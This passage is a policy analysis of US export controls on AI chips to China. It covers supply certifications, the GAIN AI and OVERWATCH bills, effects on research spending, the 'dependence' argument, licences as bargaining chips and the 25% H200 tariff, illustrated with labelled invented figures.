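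## Protecting domestic capability

Officials who talk about protecting domestic capability sometimes mean American companies' access to chips. When Nvidia is short of chips, its sales abroad may make American companies wait longer for theirs. At other times, officials mean the ability of American companies to invent and produce better chips in ten years' time. An export ban can improve access while harming invention.

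Suppose, with invented figures, that an American company can make 10 million AI chips a year, sells them for $25,000 each and spends 8% of its revenue on research. China would buy 2 million. American buyers want 12 million in a boom and 7 million in a slump.

| | Chips for American buyers | Revenue | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, exports allowed | 8 million | $250 billion | $20 billion |
| Boom, exports banned | 10 million | $250 billion | $20 billion |
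| Slump, exports allowed | 7 million | $225 billion | $18 billion |
| Slump, exports banned | 7 million | $175 billion | $14 billion |

In the boom, the ban gives American buyers 2 million more chips and costs the company nothing, because it sells them at home. In the slump, buyers gain no chips from the ban, and research spending falls by $4 billion. People who argue about a ban during a boom therefore tend to see only the benefit.

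The example is oversimplified. Chinese demand would push up the price during a boom, so a ban would cost the chipmaker some revenue even then. The example also counts only the chipmaker's research, although American AI developers would use some of the extra 2 million chips for their own research.

### When chips for China displace chips for Americans

A finished AI chip needs a processor from a foundry such as TSMC, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory on a common base. Whichever of these is scarcest limits how many chips can be made.

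A Chinese order displaces an American one only if it uses inputs that are scarce. The H200 and the newer B300 use much the same inputs, and TSMC makes both on closely related production processes. An H200 has one large piece of processor silicon and 141 gigabytes of memory, while a B300 has two pieces and 288 gigabytes. Two H200s therefore use roughly as much silicon and memory as one B300.

If either input is scarce, making a million H200s for China means making about 500,000 fewer B300s. Each B300 does 2.25 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200, so American buyers would lose the equivalent of 1.1 million H200s, slightly more compute than China would gain.

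Selling H200s that are already in a warehouse doesn't reduce the supply of other chips. Making new H200s doesn't either, if the shortage is of something they don't use. Nvidia's latest chips, the Rubin generation, need a newer TSMC process and a newer type of memory, so a shortage of those would not by itself make H200s compete with Rubin chips for supplies. This is less true over a year or two, because memory companies can convert production lines from one type of memory to another.

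### Checking the supply certification

The supply certification in the January 2026 rule protects American orders for the exporter's own advanced chips. It also protects foundry capacity for chips going to American users, no matter who designs them.

Neither part of the certification covers the supply of memory. If AMD wanted memory for chips ordered in the United States and Nvidia bought it for H200s instead, Nvidia's own customers would face no delay and no foundry capacity would move. Nvidia could truthfully certify both points while an American buyer waited longer for AMD's chips. Packaging is less clear, because TSMC does much of it and BIS could reasonably count that as foundry capacity.

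BIS can check the part about American orders if it is willing to audit the exporter. It could ask for each order's date and its promised and actual delivery dates, then see whether waits grew after Chinese shipments began. But the rule allows for "normal lead times", and if every customer has been waiting nine months, an exporter could argue that nine months is normal. An order book also leaves out companies that never ordered because a salesman discouraged them. And an exporter can shorten its queue by raising prices, which still leaves American buyers without chips.

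The part about foundry capacity is much harder to establish, because it depends on what TSMC would otherwise have made. The independent laboratory can't verify it, since it tests only the chips' technical specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 100 extra applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. Agencies' paperwork estimates are often unrealistic, but 17 minutes is far too little time to document the state of the world's foundries.

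Nvidia's sales in 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether exports delay American orders. In August it told investors that it was short of supply, and over the next two months or so it sold licensed Hopper chips to China. If those licences followed the January rule, Nvidia had certified that the sales would not delay any American order. That may well be true, because Nvidia already had unsold H200s and the shortage may have been of newer chips. But Nvidia hasn't published the order data that outsiders would need to check.

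### The GAIN AI Act

The supply certification descends from a bill that went further. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. According to Mondaq, an exporter would have had to certify that:

- it had offered the chips to American buyers first, a "right of first refusal"
- it had no backlog of American requests and didn't expect the export to create one
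- it was not giving foreign customers better prices or terms
- foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their own home markets

The last condition would have been the hardest to meet. Alibaba rents out computing power in many countries, and Nvidia could hardly have promised that none of those rentals would take business from Amazon.

Banks said on a podcast that, under the bill, companies couldn't sell chips to China or other adversaries while Americans were still waiting for them, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). His allies included Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, urged senators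 to drop the provision.

The Senate passed GAIN anyway in October 2025, in a package of supposedly uncontroversial amendments to the annual defence bill. Two House members proposed a similar measure but could not get a floor vote, according to Baker Botts' *America First for AI Chips*. By December negotiators were expected to leave GAIN out of the final bill, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), and it did not become law.

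The companies' positions mostly followed their interests. Microsoft, which buys huge numbers of AI chips, supported the bill publicly, and Amazon's cloud unit reportedly supported it privately, according to Business Recorder. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, opposed it. Banks said he wanted to help small businesses and startups, but a right of first refusal most benefits the buyers who can afford the largest orders.

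Much of the argument was about whether there was a chip shortage. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act held that Americans lost the use of every advanced chip sold abroad. In its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation rejected the idea that sales to China did no harm at home. According to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*, Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill addressed "a problem that does not exist".

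Nvidia's own statements made this harder to believe. In November 2025 Jensen Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", according to GamesBeat. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* explains that after an earlier remark of this kind, Nvidia had distinguished between selling chips and renting them in the cloud. The distinction is fair, since a cloud company can run out of chips to rent while Nvidia still has some to sell, but that company is then likely to order more.

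Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, sets out the opponents' case in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. He quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. That forecast now looks wrong, given what Nvidia told investors thirteen months later.

The claim that there was no shortage also undercuts the opponents' warnings. If American orders are never delayed, a ban on exports while those orders are backlogged would block no sales. The bill's burden would then have come from its other conditions and the time needed to prove compliance.

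Those costs could still have been substantial. Howell argues that licensing paperwork could slow deliveries to American customers as well as foreign ones. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* points out that foreign buyers would offer less for chips that an American buyer could take at the last minute. It also argues that the bill is so ambiguous that officials could easily second-guess an exporter who had tried to comply. The effect on prices matters less in a boom, when Nvidia has other customers, but the ambiguity would be a problem at any time.

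Banks says that the Trump administration put the bill's core principles into the January 2026 rule. The rule does include the backlog test, which is the easiest part of the bill to defend, but it has no right of first refusal, no condition on prices and no ban on competing with Americans abroad.

Banks then tried to write the supply test into law through another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Exporters now certify to BIS. Under the bill, before approving licences for less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not undermine American supply or divert foundry capacity. The Senate included the Act in its 2027 defence bill, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

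In September 2026 ITI, a technology trade group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, opposed this bill and two related ones. The AI developer Anthropic left the group over the issue, according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026). On 9 December, WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) published the senator's announcement that the measure was in the defence bill.

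The bill would stop BIS from dropping the supply test by rewriting its own rule, and it would give Congress an official to blame if the certification proved false. But the certified claim would be no easier to check, because the Commerce Department would still depend on exporters and foundries for the data.

### Does lost revenue mean less research?

Opponents of export controls often argue that chip companies pay for research out of sales, so that losing China means inventing less. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, puts numbers on the claim. In 2024 Chinese buyers accounted for $151.3 billion of the world's $630.5 billion in chip sales, and American companies supplied 50.7% of that:

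0.507 × $151.3 billion = $76.7 billion

If the United States and China stopped trading chips altogether, American companies would lose all of it in the first year. They spend an average of 17.7% of revenue on research, so ITIF expects research to fall by 17.7% of $76.7 billion, or about $13.6 billion. It repeats the calculation for smaller losses of Chinese revenue:

| Scenario | Chinese revenue lost | Sales lost | Research lost | Share of the industry's research |
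|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | 24% |
| Half | 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | 12% |
| Quarter | 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | 6% |
| Entity List only | 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | 2% |

ITIF states that full decoupling is hypothetical. The figures cover all chips, including those in cars and washing machines, not just AI chips.

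The model's most important assumption is that companies can't sell the chips China would have bought to anyone else. It also assumes that research falls in exact proportion to sales, and that rivals take over the Chinese business according to their existing market shares. Under these assumptions, South Korean companies gain $20.6 billion and Chinese ones only $9.1 billion.

That split is doubtful because ITIF assumes, for simplicity, that American companies have the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip. Under that assumption, they would lose $20.1 billion of memory sales in China, but Micron, the largest American memory maker, had only about $25 billion in revenue worldwide in its 2024 fiscal year. The assumption doesn't change the $77 billion total, which comes from the overall market share, but it probably exaggerates South Korea's gain.

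CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks as of September 2024. It uses their statements to investors to identify which ones the controls affected. It then compares research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after both the May 2019 restrictions on Huawei and the October 2022 chip controls.

| Change over two years | Affected companies | Other companies |
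|---|---|---|
| Research spending after 2019 | About +30% | About +30% |
| Patent filings after 2019 | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after 2022 | +68% | +27% |

There are no patent figures for the later period, because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after filing. The study's introduction nevertheless credits the companies affected in 2022 with more patents. No management team told investors that the 2019 restrictions had reduced innovation.

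The study's leading explanation for the rise in companies' research spending is that the 2022 controls hit sellers of AI chips and the equipment to make them, and those companies then had an enormous boom. It also mentions government subsidies, large market shares and continued access to the best customers and suppliers. It does not suggest that losing Chinese customers caused the increase.

But if the boom could hide the effect of the controls, the study can't rule out some harm. If the affected companies would have raised their spending by 75% without the controls, then the controls reduced that increase by 7 percentage points, and the published figure would still be 68%. The sample may also make the results look better than they should, since it excludes any company that did badly enough to drop out of the index by 2024. And two years is a short period for an industry that takes several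 years to design a new chip.

The two studies could both be right, because they examine different restrictions. ITIF simulates a complete break in trade, while CSIS looks at actual spending under controls that covered particular buyers or the most advanced products, and finds no visible damage. ITIF's closest scenario to the Huawei restrictions, the one for the Entity List, predicts a 2% fall in research. A fall that small would be nearly impossible to see in companies whose research spending was growing by 30%.

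The New York Fed study, which covers many industries, found lower revenue and profits at suppliers that had lost Chinese customers. Smaller companies may therefore have suffered in ways that an index of 30 successful companies would not show.

### Nvidia's research budget in the boom

Nvidia has increased its research spending rapidly while its Chinese business has shrunk:

| Period | Revenue | Research | Research as a share of revenue |
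|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $12.9 billion | 9.9% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $18.5 billion | 8.6% |
| First half of fiscal 2026 | $90.8 billion | $8.3 billion | 9.1% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | $177.8 billion | $13.4 billion | 7.5% |

In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's revenue from China fell by $5.3 billion while its research spending rose by 43%. Nvidia might have spent even more with more Chinese sales, so the increase doesn't refute the argument that lost revenue reduces research. A rough upper estimate of its lost Chinese revenue that year is $27 billion. At the industry average of 17.7% of revenue, that would have paid for $4.8 billion of research.

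Nvidia doesn't spend at that rate, though. Its revenue grew by $85.4 billion in fiscal 2026 and its research spending by $5.6 billion, or 6.5 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. On that basis, the missing $27 billion would have added about $1.8 billion to research spending, a little under 10% of what Nvidia spent.

Nvidia could also have found the money elsewhere. It returned $41.1 billion to shareholders that year through dividends and share buybacks, more than eight times even the higher estimate. Its research was evidently not short of cash, and seems more likely to have been limited by the number of good engineers the company could hire or of worthwhile projects.

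The revenue argument should be weakest for Nvidia, which has benefited more than any other company from the AI boom. Nvidia also owns no chip factories, so its research budget has little bearing on America's ability to manufacture chips. Factory subsidies support that ability more directly.

### In a slump

ITIF assumes that companies can't replace lost sales. That is wrong for AI chips during a shortage, but it would be about right in a slump, when an American company that lost a Chinese order would have no other buyer.

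Nvidia could probably protect its research budget even then. In the quarter to October 2026, it had sales of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so it kept $86.6 billion after paying for production. Research and all its other operating expenses came to $9.2 billion. With half the sales at the same margin, Nvidia would have kept $43.3 billion, more than four times those expenses.

The margin would probably fall. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is about 13 times what Nvidia spent on production in the October quarter. If customers stopped buying and Nvidia had to write off a tenth of the commitments, it would lose $39 billion, more than the $34 billion of operating profit left in the halved quarter. Chinese buyers for those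 chips would then be very valuable to Nvidia.

Smaller companies would have less room. A hypothetical company might have $1 billion in sales, a fifth of them in China. If production costs 55 cents per dollar of sales, research costs $180 million and other expenses are $120 million, its profit is $150 million.

If a slump cuts sales outside China by $200 million, profit falls to $60 million and the research can continue. If export controls also eliminate the $200 million of Chinese sales, the company makes a $30 million loss and has to borrow or cut research. Borrowing may be difficult, because the New York Fed study found that banks lent less to suppliers whose Chinese customers had been restricted.

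The supply certification would do little harm in a slump, because no American buyers would be waiting for chips. Limits on performance would not ease in the same way, because the OVERWATCH Act would extend the ban on selling the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, regardless of demand.

Even if Washington lifted its limits to help chip companies through a slump, the companies might not sell much more to China. Beijing has been letting in fewer H200s than BIS has licensed, and weak demand for American chips elsewhere would give it no reason to let in more.

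## Whether the three goals conflict, and the goals added later

In the examples so far, every AI chip sold to China helps American exporters and hurts the effort to hold China back. Some officials and Nvidia dispute the second part, arguing that American sales slow the growth of China's own chip industry. If they are right, selling chips serves both goals, and the main remaining conflict is with American buyers when chips are scarce.

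### The dependence argument

In July 2025, the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as wanting to sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, but that the United States wanted to stay a step ahead of what Chinese companies could build. David Sacks of the White House said the same day that the sales would help keep Huawei from winning more of the world market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

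Jensen Huang of Nvidia talks more about developers. He said in October 2025 that about half the world's AI researchers are in China, and that it was "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology". He also said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, according to a transcript from Ray Data Co (2026).

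The dependence argument has three premises:

1. If Washington allows it, Chinese companies will buy American chips instead of Chinese ones.
2. Chinese chipmakers will then earn less, learn less from customers and improve more slowly.
3. This will set China back by more than the American chips help it.

### Would American chips replace Chinese ones?

Chinese companies want Nvidia's products. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000), about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

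A company can buy American chips without buying fewer Chinese ones, and when chips are scarce it will buy both. A lack of fast memory seems to limit Huawei's output, and while that lasts, Huawei can probably sell every AI chip it makes. An H200 sold to Alibaba then adds to China's compute without reducing Huawei's sales.

The Chinese government also influences how companies divide their purchases. In July 2026 its officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but the government wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). AsiaOne puts the likely total at fewer than 200,000 chips. Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000, but most of those must stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).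 This arrangement gives companies American chips for the work that Huawei's chips do worst, while Huawei keeps its customers.

AsiaOne's sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October.

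Sacks himself had doubts within days of President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He thought China had worked out the American strategy and wanted to make its own semiconductors. China could easily have learned the strategy from Lutnick, who had described it on television as getting Chinese developers addicted.

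### Would lost orders slow China's chipmakers?

There is reasonable evidence that cutting off supplies speeds up import substitution. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that American controls led Chinese companies and research organisations to invest in substitutes at an unprecedented pace, and persuaded some that had been less committed to self-reliance to pursue it. Brookings concludes that the United States should limit China's economic incentives to speed up AI chip development, because Huawei might otherwise catch up and use its large base of devices abroad to draw foreign customers into all-Huawei systems.

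Critics reply that the Chinese government will support its industry whatever Washington does. China launched its "Made in China 2025" plan seven years before the first AI chip controls and, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, has spent more than $150 billion on its semiconductor industry since 2014. That averages about $13 billion a year. If American companies sold China 200,000 H200s a year for $5 billion, and Chinese companies lost orders of the same value, the Chinese government could replace all of the lost revenue with less than 40% of that average.

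Huawei would find experience harder to replace than money. It needs customers who will run its chips in large clusters and report problems, and companies that can get Nvidia's chips would rather not do this. But Beijing can press companies to use Huawei's chips anyway, as it did with DeepSeek, though the resulting training run failed.

Restoring sales may also fail to undo the effect of a cut-off. In 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip design software to China and lifted the restriction weeks later. CSIS reports that Beijing had meanwhile moved funding to Chinese software companies, and that its sense of urgency outlasted the restriction. On this evidence, the dependence argument was a better reason not to impose controls in 2022 than it is to loosen them now. The Diplomat (2025) similarly judged that the H20 decision came too late to keep China selectively dependent.

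Huang's argument relies on lock-in, meaning that developers who have written software for one company's chips find it hard to switch. Patel objected that Tesla and Apple had sold cars and phones in China without locking anyone in. Huang replied that computing is different and gave the example of x86 and ARM, two long-lived families of processor designs, according to Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026). CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) questions whether selling chips will create lasting dependence. Lock-in can also favour Huawei, because companies that run their finished models on Chinese chips will write a lot of software for those chips, even while they train on Nvidia's.

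Another problem with Lutnick's plan is that the chip has to be better than Huawei's to keep Chinese buyers dependent, but worse than what American companies use in order to hold those buyers back. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, likewise told senators that the world's AI infrastructure should be "built on American technology" and that Americans should have the most advanced chips first. Both aims can be met only while Huawei is well behind. Huawei plans to match the H200 by the end of 2027. If it does, officials would have to offer China something better, probably one of the Blackwell chips that Congress is preparing to ban.

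### How the answer depends on time

Even if American sales do slow China's chipmakers, the harm to the United States comes before the benefit, because Chinese companies can use imported chips at once, while lost orders hold back China's domestic production only over several years. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* therefore treats the speed of AI progress as the central question. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 and supports strong controls. The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that controls would keep working if such advances took a decade or more, because China could build its own chip industry in the meantime.

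Suppose, with invented figures, that China makes 300,000 H200-equivalents in the first year. Without American sales, its output grows by 60% a year. If the United States sells it 500,000 chips a year, its output grows by only 40% a year. Ignoring chips that wear out, China's total supply after n years, in millions, is

without American sales: 0.5 × (1.6ⁿ − 1)

with American sales: 0.75 × (1.4ⁿ − 1) + 0.5n

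| Years | Without American sales | With American sales |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 6 | 7.9 million | 7.9 million |
| 10 | 54.5 million | 25.9 million |

In the first scenario, the decisive advances in AI come after three years. By then, chip sales have given China about 80% more compute, and the slower growth of its chip industry comes too late to help the United States.

In the second case, the American chips arrive after ten years. By then they are a small part of China's supply, and slower growth has left China with less than half the compute it would otherwise have had. Exporting chips and holding back China are now compatible goals.

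Officials don't know which scenario they are in. Suppose they think these are the only two possibilities, and that a doubling of China's compute is as bad as a halving is good. Then selling is the better choice if they put the chance of the three-year scenario below about 55%.

That calculation assumes the dependence argument's first two premises are true. If American sales slowed the growth of Chinese output only to 50% a year, it would take more than seven years for China to have fewer chips than it would have had without the sales. If Beijing kept its chipmakers growing at 60% a year despite the sales, that would never happen, and China would gain 500,000 chips every year. Beijing's subsidies and its rationing of imports make a small slowdown, or none, more plausible than a large one. So for now the two goals probably conflict whenever American chips reach China.

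China's dependence on foreign chips could have a security benefit apart from its effect on Huawei. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that controls might make China less reliant on Taiwan's chip factories while the United States still depended on them. Chinese leaders might then see a war over Taiwan as less harmful to themselves. But dependence wouldn't be much of a deterrent unless China bought a large share of its AI chips from Taiwan, which Beijing is trying to avoid.

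### Do security and prosperity have to conflict?

Economists often describe national security as a choice between guns and butter, in which a country can have more of one only by giving up some of the other. Quah (2025), in *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry*, argues that whether this trade-off exists depends on the policy. What Quah calls industry-disrupting policies, such as a tariff whose proceeds pay for weapons, improve security but harm the economy. Industry-enabling policies, such as subsidies for technology with military and civilian uses, improve both.

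In Quah's model, a government with a limited budget chooses the mix of policies that maximises

(1 − λ)y + λS

Here y is economic performance, S is national security, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight the government puts on security.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the choice can change suddenly. Each billion dollars spent on an enabling policy adds 3 points to economic performance and 1 to security. Each billion spent on a disrupting policy takes 2 points from economic performance and adds 4 to security. If security has a weight of λ and economic performance a weight of 1 − λ, the enabling policy is worth 3 − 2λ per billion and the disrupting one 6λ − 2, so they are equal when λ is 0.625. If λ is just below that value, a government with $10 billion spends it all on the enabling policy and gains 30 points of economic performance and 10 of security. If λ is just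 above it, the government spends it all on the disrupting policy, loses 20 points of economic performance and gains 40 of security.

In the full model, returns diminish as spending rises, so the government doesn't abandon enabling policies altogether, but the shift is still abrupt. If two rivals always match each other's level of concern, one government crossing the threshold causes the other to cross it too, which leaves both poorer without making either safer.

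The paper is a preliminary draft with little evidence, and its model assumes that every policy in it improves security, but people dispute whether selling chips to China does. Still, Quah's distinction corrects a common way of stating the third premise. Refusing a licence may force a choice between security and export income, but the conflict comes from that policy, and another policy could serve both goals.

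### Licences as bargaining chips

American officials have also used export controls to win concessions from China. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, for seven years. ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The company depended on American parts and soon stopped most of its operations. President Trump then offered to help ZTE and linked its case to wider trade talks with China. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its leadership.

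CSIS writes that the United States had never treated export controls as bargaining chips, and that this began to change under President Biden. The ZTE case does not fit that history well, although the ban was a punishment for breaking the rules, not a new restriction on a technology.

In 2025 the bargaining became much more open. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons, and it had built a licensing system of its own. CSIS describes a series of moves and countermoves:

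| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April | Imposes very high tariffs | Puts export controls on several rare earths |
| May | Issues guidance on Huawei's AI chips, then restricts chip design software and ethane | Stops rare earth exports after the guidance |
| June | Agrees to lift the new restrictions and allow H20 sales | Agrees to license rare earths |
| September to October | Extends controls to subsidiaries of listed companies | Announces much wider rare earth controls, including on some goods made abroad |
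| End of October | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries for a year | Suspends key parts of its new controls for a year |

Unlike ethane, which factories use to make plastics, the H20 chip has an obvious connection to national security. But Lutnick said the renewed H20 sales were linked to a deal on rare earth magnets, according to Newsio. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales also followed a meeting with President Xi Jinping, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

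Such a trade can be worthwhile. When China restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, its rare earth shipments there fell by 78% in two months, according to CSIS. Similar losses could stop American factories, including some that make weapons. If exporting a limited number of older AI chips prevented that, even an official who cared only about military strength might accept the deal. But Bresnick (2026) warns in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the administration may be giving up long-term technological advantage for short-term stability.

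Chips are also an awkward bargaining tool. A magnet factory needs a steady supply of rare earths, but an AI chip keeps working for years, so Washington loses much of its leverage once China has a large stock. FDD's *China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips* (2025) endorses the view that sales would turn "scarcity into stockpiles". Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports also suggests that it values the offer less than Washington hoped.

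The administration's reasons for selling chips don't fit together well either. If selling H20s helps the United States by making Chinese developers dependent, Washington should want to sell them whether or not it gets magnets in return. A concession, however, would presumably harm the United States in some way. Both governments could expect to gain from a sale if they judged its effects differently, but then at least one would probably be wrong about China's chip industry.

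The most serious objection to bargaining with export controls is that a government must be willing to drop a control to trade it away, while allies want to know that it will last. In 2023 ASML made 29% of its sales in China, so the Netherlands gives up a lot of business when it restricts exports at Washington's request. CSIS reports that allies fear being left with the costs if the United States then reverses course. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar point about Japan and Taiwan, whose companies have to plan around American rules that keep changing.

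The truce also seems to have slowed ordinary security work. After the October 2025 talks, the United States effectively paused any export control that might affect China, according to CSIS. That helps explain why BIS stopped adding companies to the Entity List, after adding 264 Chinese companies in 2024. For roughly a year, until the November 2026 rule on remote access ended the pause, bargaining limited what officials could do about known weaknesses in the controls.

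The uncertainty also hurts American companies. In a CSIS survey from March 2026, 54% of semiconductor and information technology companies said they had lost business because of licensing delays. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, argue that every reversal makes the United States look like a less reliable supplier and gives China more reason to make its own chips. Customers in other countries may also come to see the United States as less reliable.

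### Charging for permission

The government has also tried to raise money from chip sales. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s to China in return for 15% of the proceeds, and for the H200 it asked for 25%. Esposito and Sergi report that Trump described the United States as "getting 25% of the chips, in terms of the dollar value".

There is a sensible economic case for a charge. By limiting sales, the government makes each permitted chip more valuable, and Chinese buyers have shown they will pay well above the normal price. A charge gives the public a share of that extra value, which would otherwise go to Nvidia or to middlemen. In practice, Nvidia paid the 25% charge out of its own income.

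The legal case is weaker, especially for the 15% share. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The 2018 export control act also forbids the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government set it as a percentage of the cargo's value, which made it a tax rather than a fee for services. A 15% share of revenue looks similar, since it does not depend on the cost of processing a licence.

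The administration's defenders can point out that Nvidia agreed to the arrangement, though it had little choice because it couldn't legally sell the chips without a licence. A better defence is that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. If the H20s went straight from there to China, nobody exported them from an American state, and the ban might not apply. Nvidia was the company best placed to bring the question to court, but it had an obvious reason not to antagonise the officials who decide on its licences.

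For the H200, the administration used an import tariff instead. The chips have to enter the United States for testing, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this route as the means of collecting the 25%. The tariff covers two narrow ranges of performance:

- a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200
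- a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second, which fits AMD's MI325X

Chips for American data centres, research, startups and several other domestic uses are exempt, according to Mayer Brown. The remaining chips are mostly bound for foreign customers.

Trump imposed the tariff in the H200 revenue arrangement under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets presidents restrict imports for national security reasons. Esposito and Sergi's claim that the arrangement has no basis in statute is therefore too strong for the tariff. The stronger objection is that the tariff is effectively an export tax, because it exempts most chips that stay in the country and applies to those that leave. It is also odd to treat chips as an import that threatens national security when they are only passing through a laboratory.

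The revenue is modest. A 25% tariff on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China comes to about $600 million if customs officials value the chips at their sale price. The 15% share of roughly $60 million in H20 sales would have been about $9 million. If all of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 sold for $25,000 each, the tariff would raise $5.5 billion.

Even so, the charge gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. The Treasury forgoes $6,250 for each $25,000 chip that BIS refuses to license. That is trivial in the federal budget, but the charge makes it harder to persuade allies that a licence decision is purely about security.

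The tariff rate is a separate instrument for raising revenue, because it changes how Nvidia and the Treasury divide the proceeds as well as how many chips Nvidia sells. But revenue is also a new goal, so the government gains one instrument and one goal. The tariff can also interfere with the older goals. If Nvidia raised its prices to cover it, Huawei's chips would become more attractive, which would undermine the goal of keeping Chinese buyers dependent on American chips.

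The tariff can also affect exports to friendly countries. Mayer Brown points out that companies owe it on covered chips they bring into the United States before selling them to any foreign customer. A company that puts H200s into servers in Texas for a buyer in Germany would pay 25% on the chips, while a competitor doing the same work in Taiwan would not pay the tariff. That gives companies a reason to assemble servers abroad, even though the government also wants to strengthen domestic industry.

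## Adding instruments and matching each to a goal

The tariff on H200 sales has side effects that officials don't want, as often happens when a government pursues a goal with a tool that acts on something else. In the 1960s several trade economists, including Jagdish Bhagwati and Harry Johnson, worked out a rule for avoiding such effects, now called the targeting principle: a government should use the instrument that acts most directly on the problem. This supplements Tinbergen's rule, which covers how many instruments a government needs but not which ones to choose.

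### The targeting principle

Suppose, with invented figures, that American buyers want a million chips a year at the world price of $25,000, and the government wants American factories to make 200,000 of them. The factories would need $30,000 a chip to make that many. A $5,000 tariff on imported chips would achieve this by raising the price of every chip to $30,000, but buyers would then want only 900,000. A $5,000 subsidy for each American-made chip would also achieve it, while leaving the price at $25,000, but would cost the Treasury $1 billion a year.

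The tariff causes an extra loss because buyers go without 100,000 chips that they valued above the world price. If the difference between that value and the world price was spread evenly from zero to $5,000 per chip, the loss is $250 million. The subsidy avoids this loss because it acts on factories, where the government wanted a change, without raising the price buyers pay.

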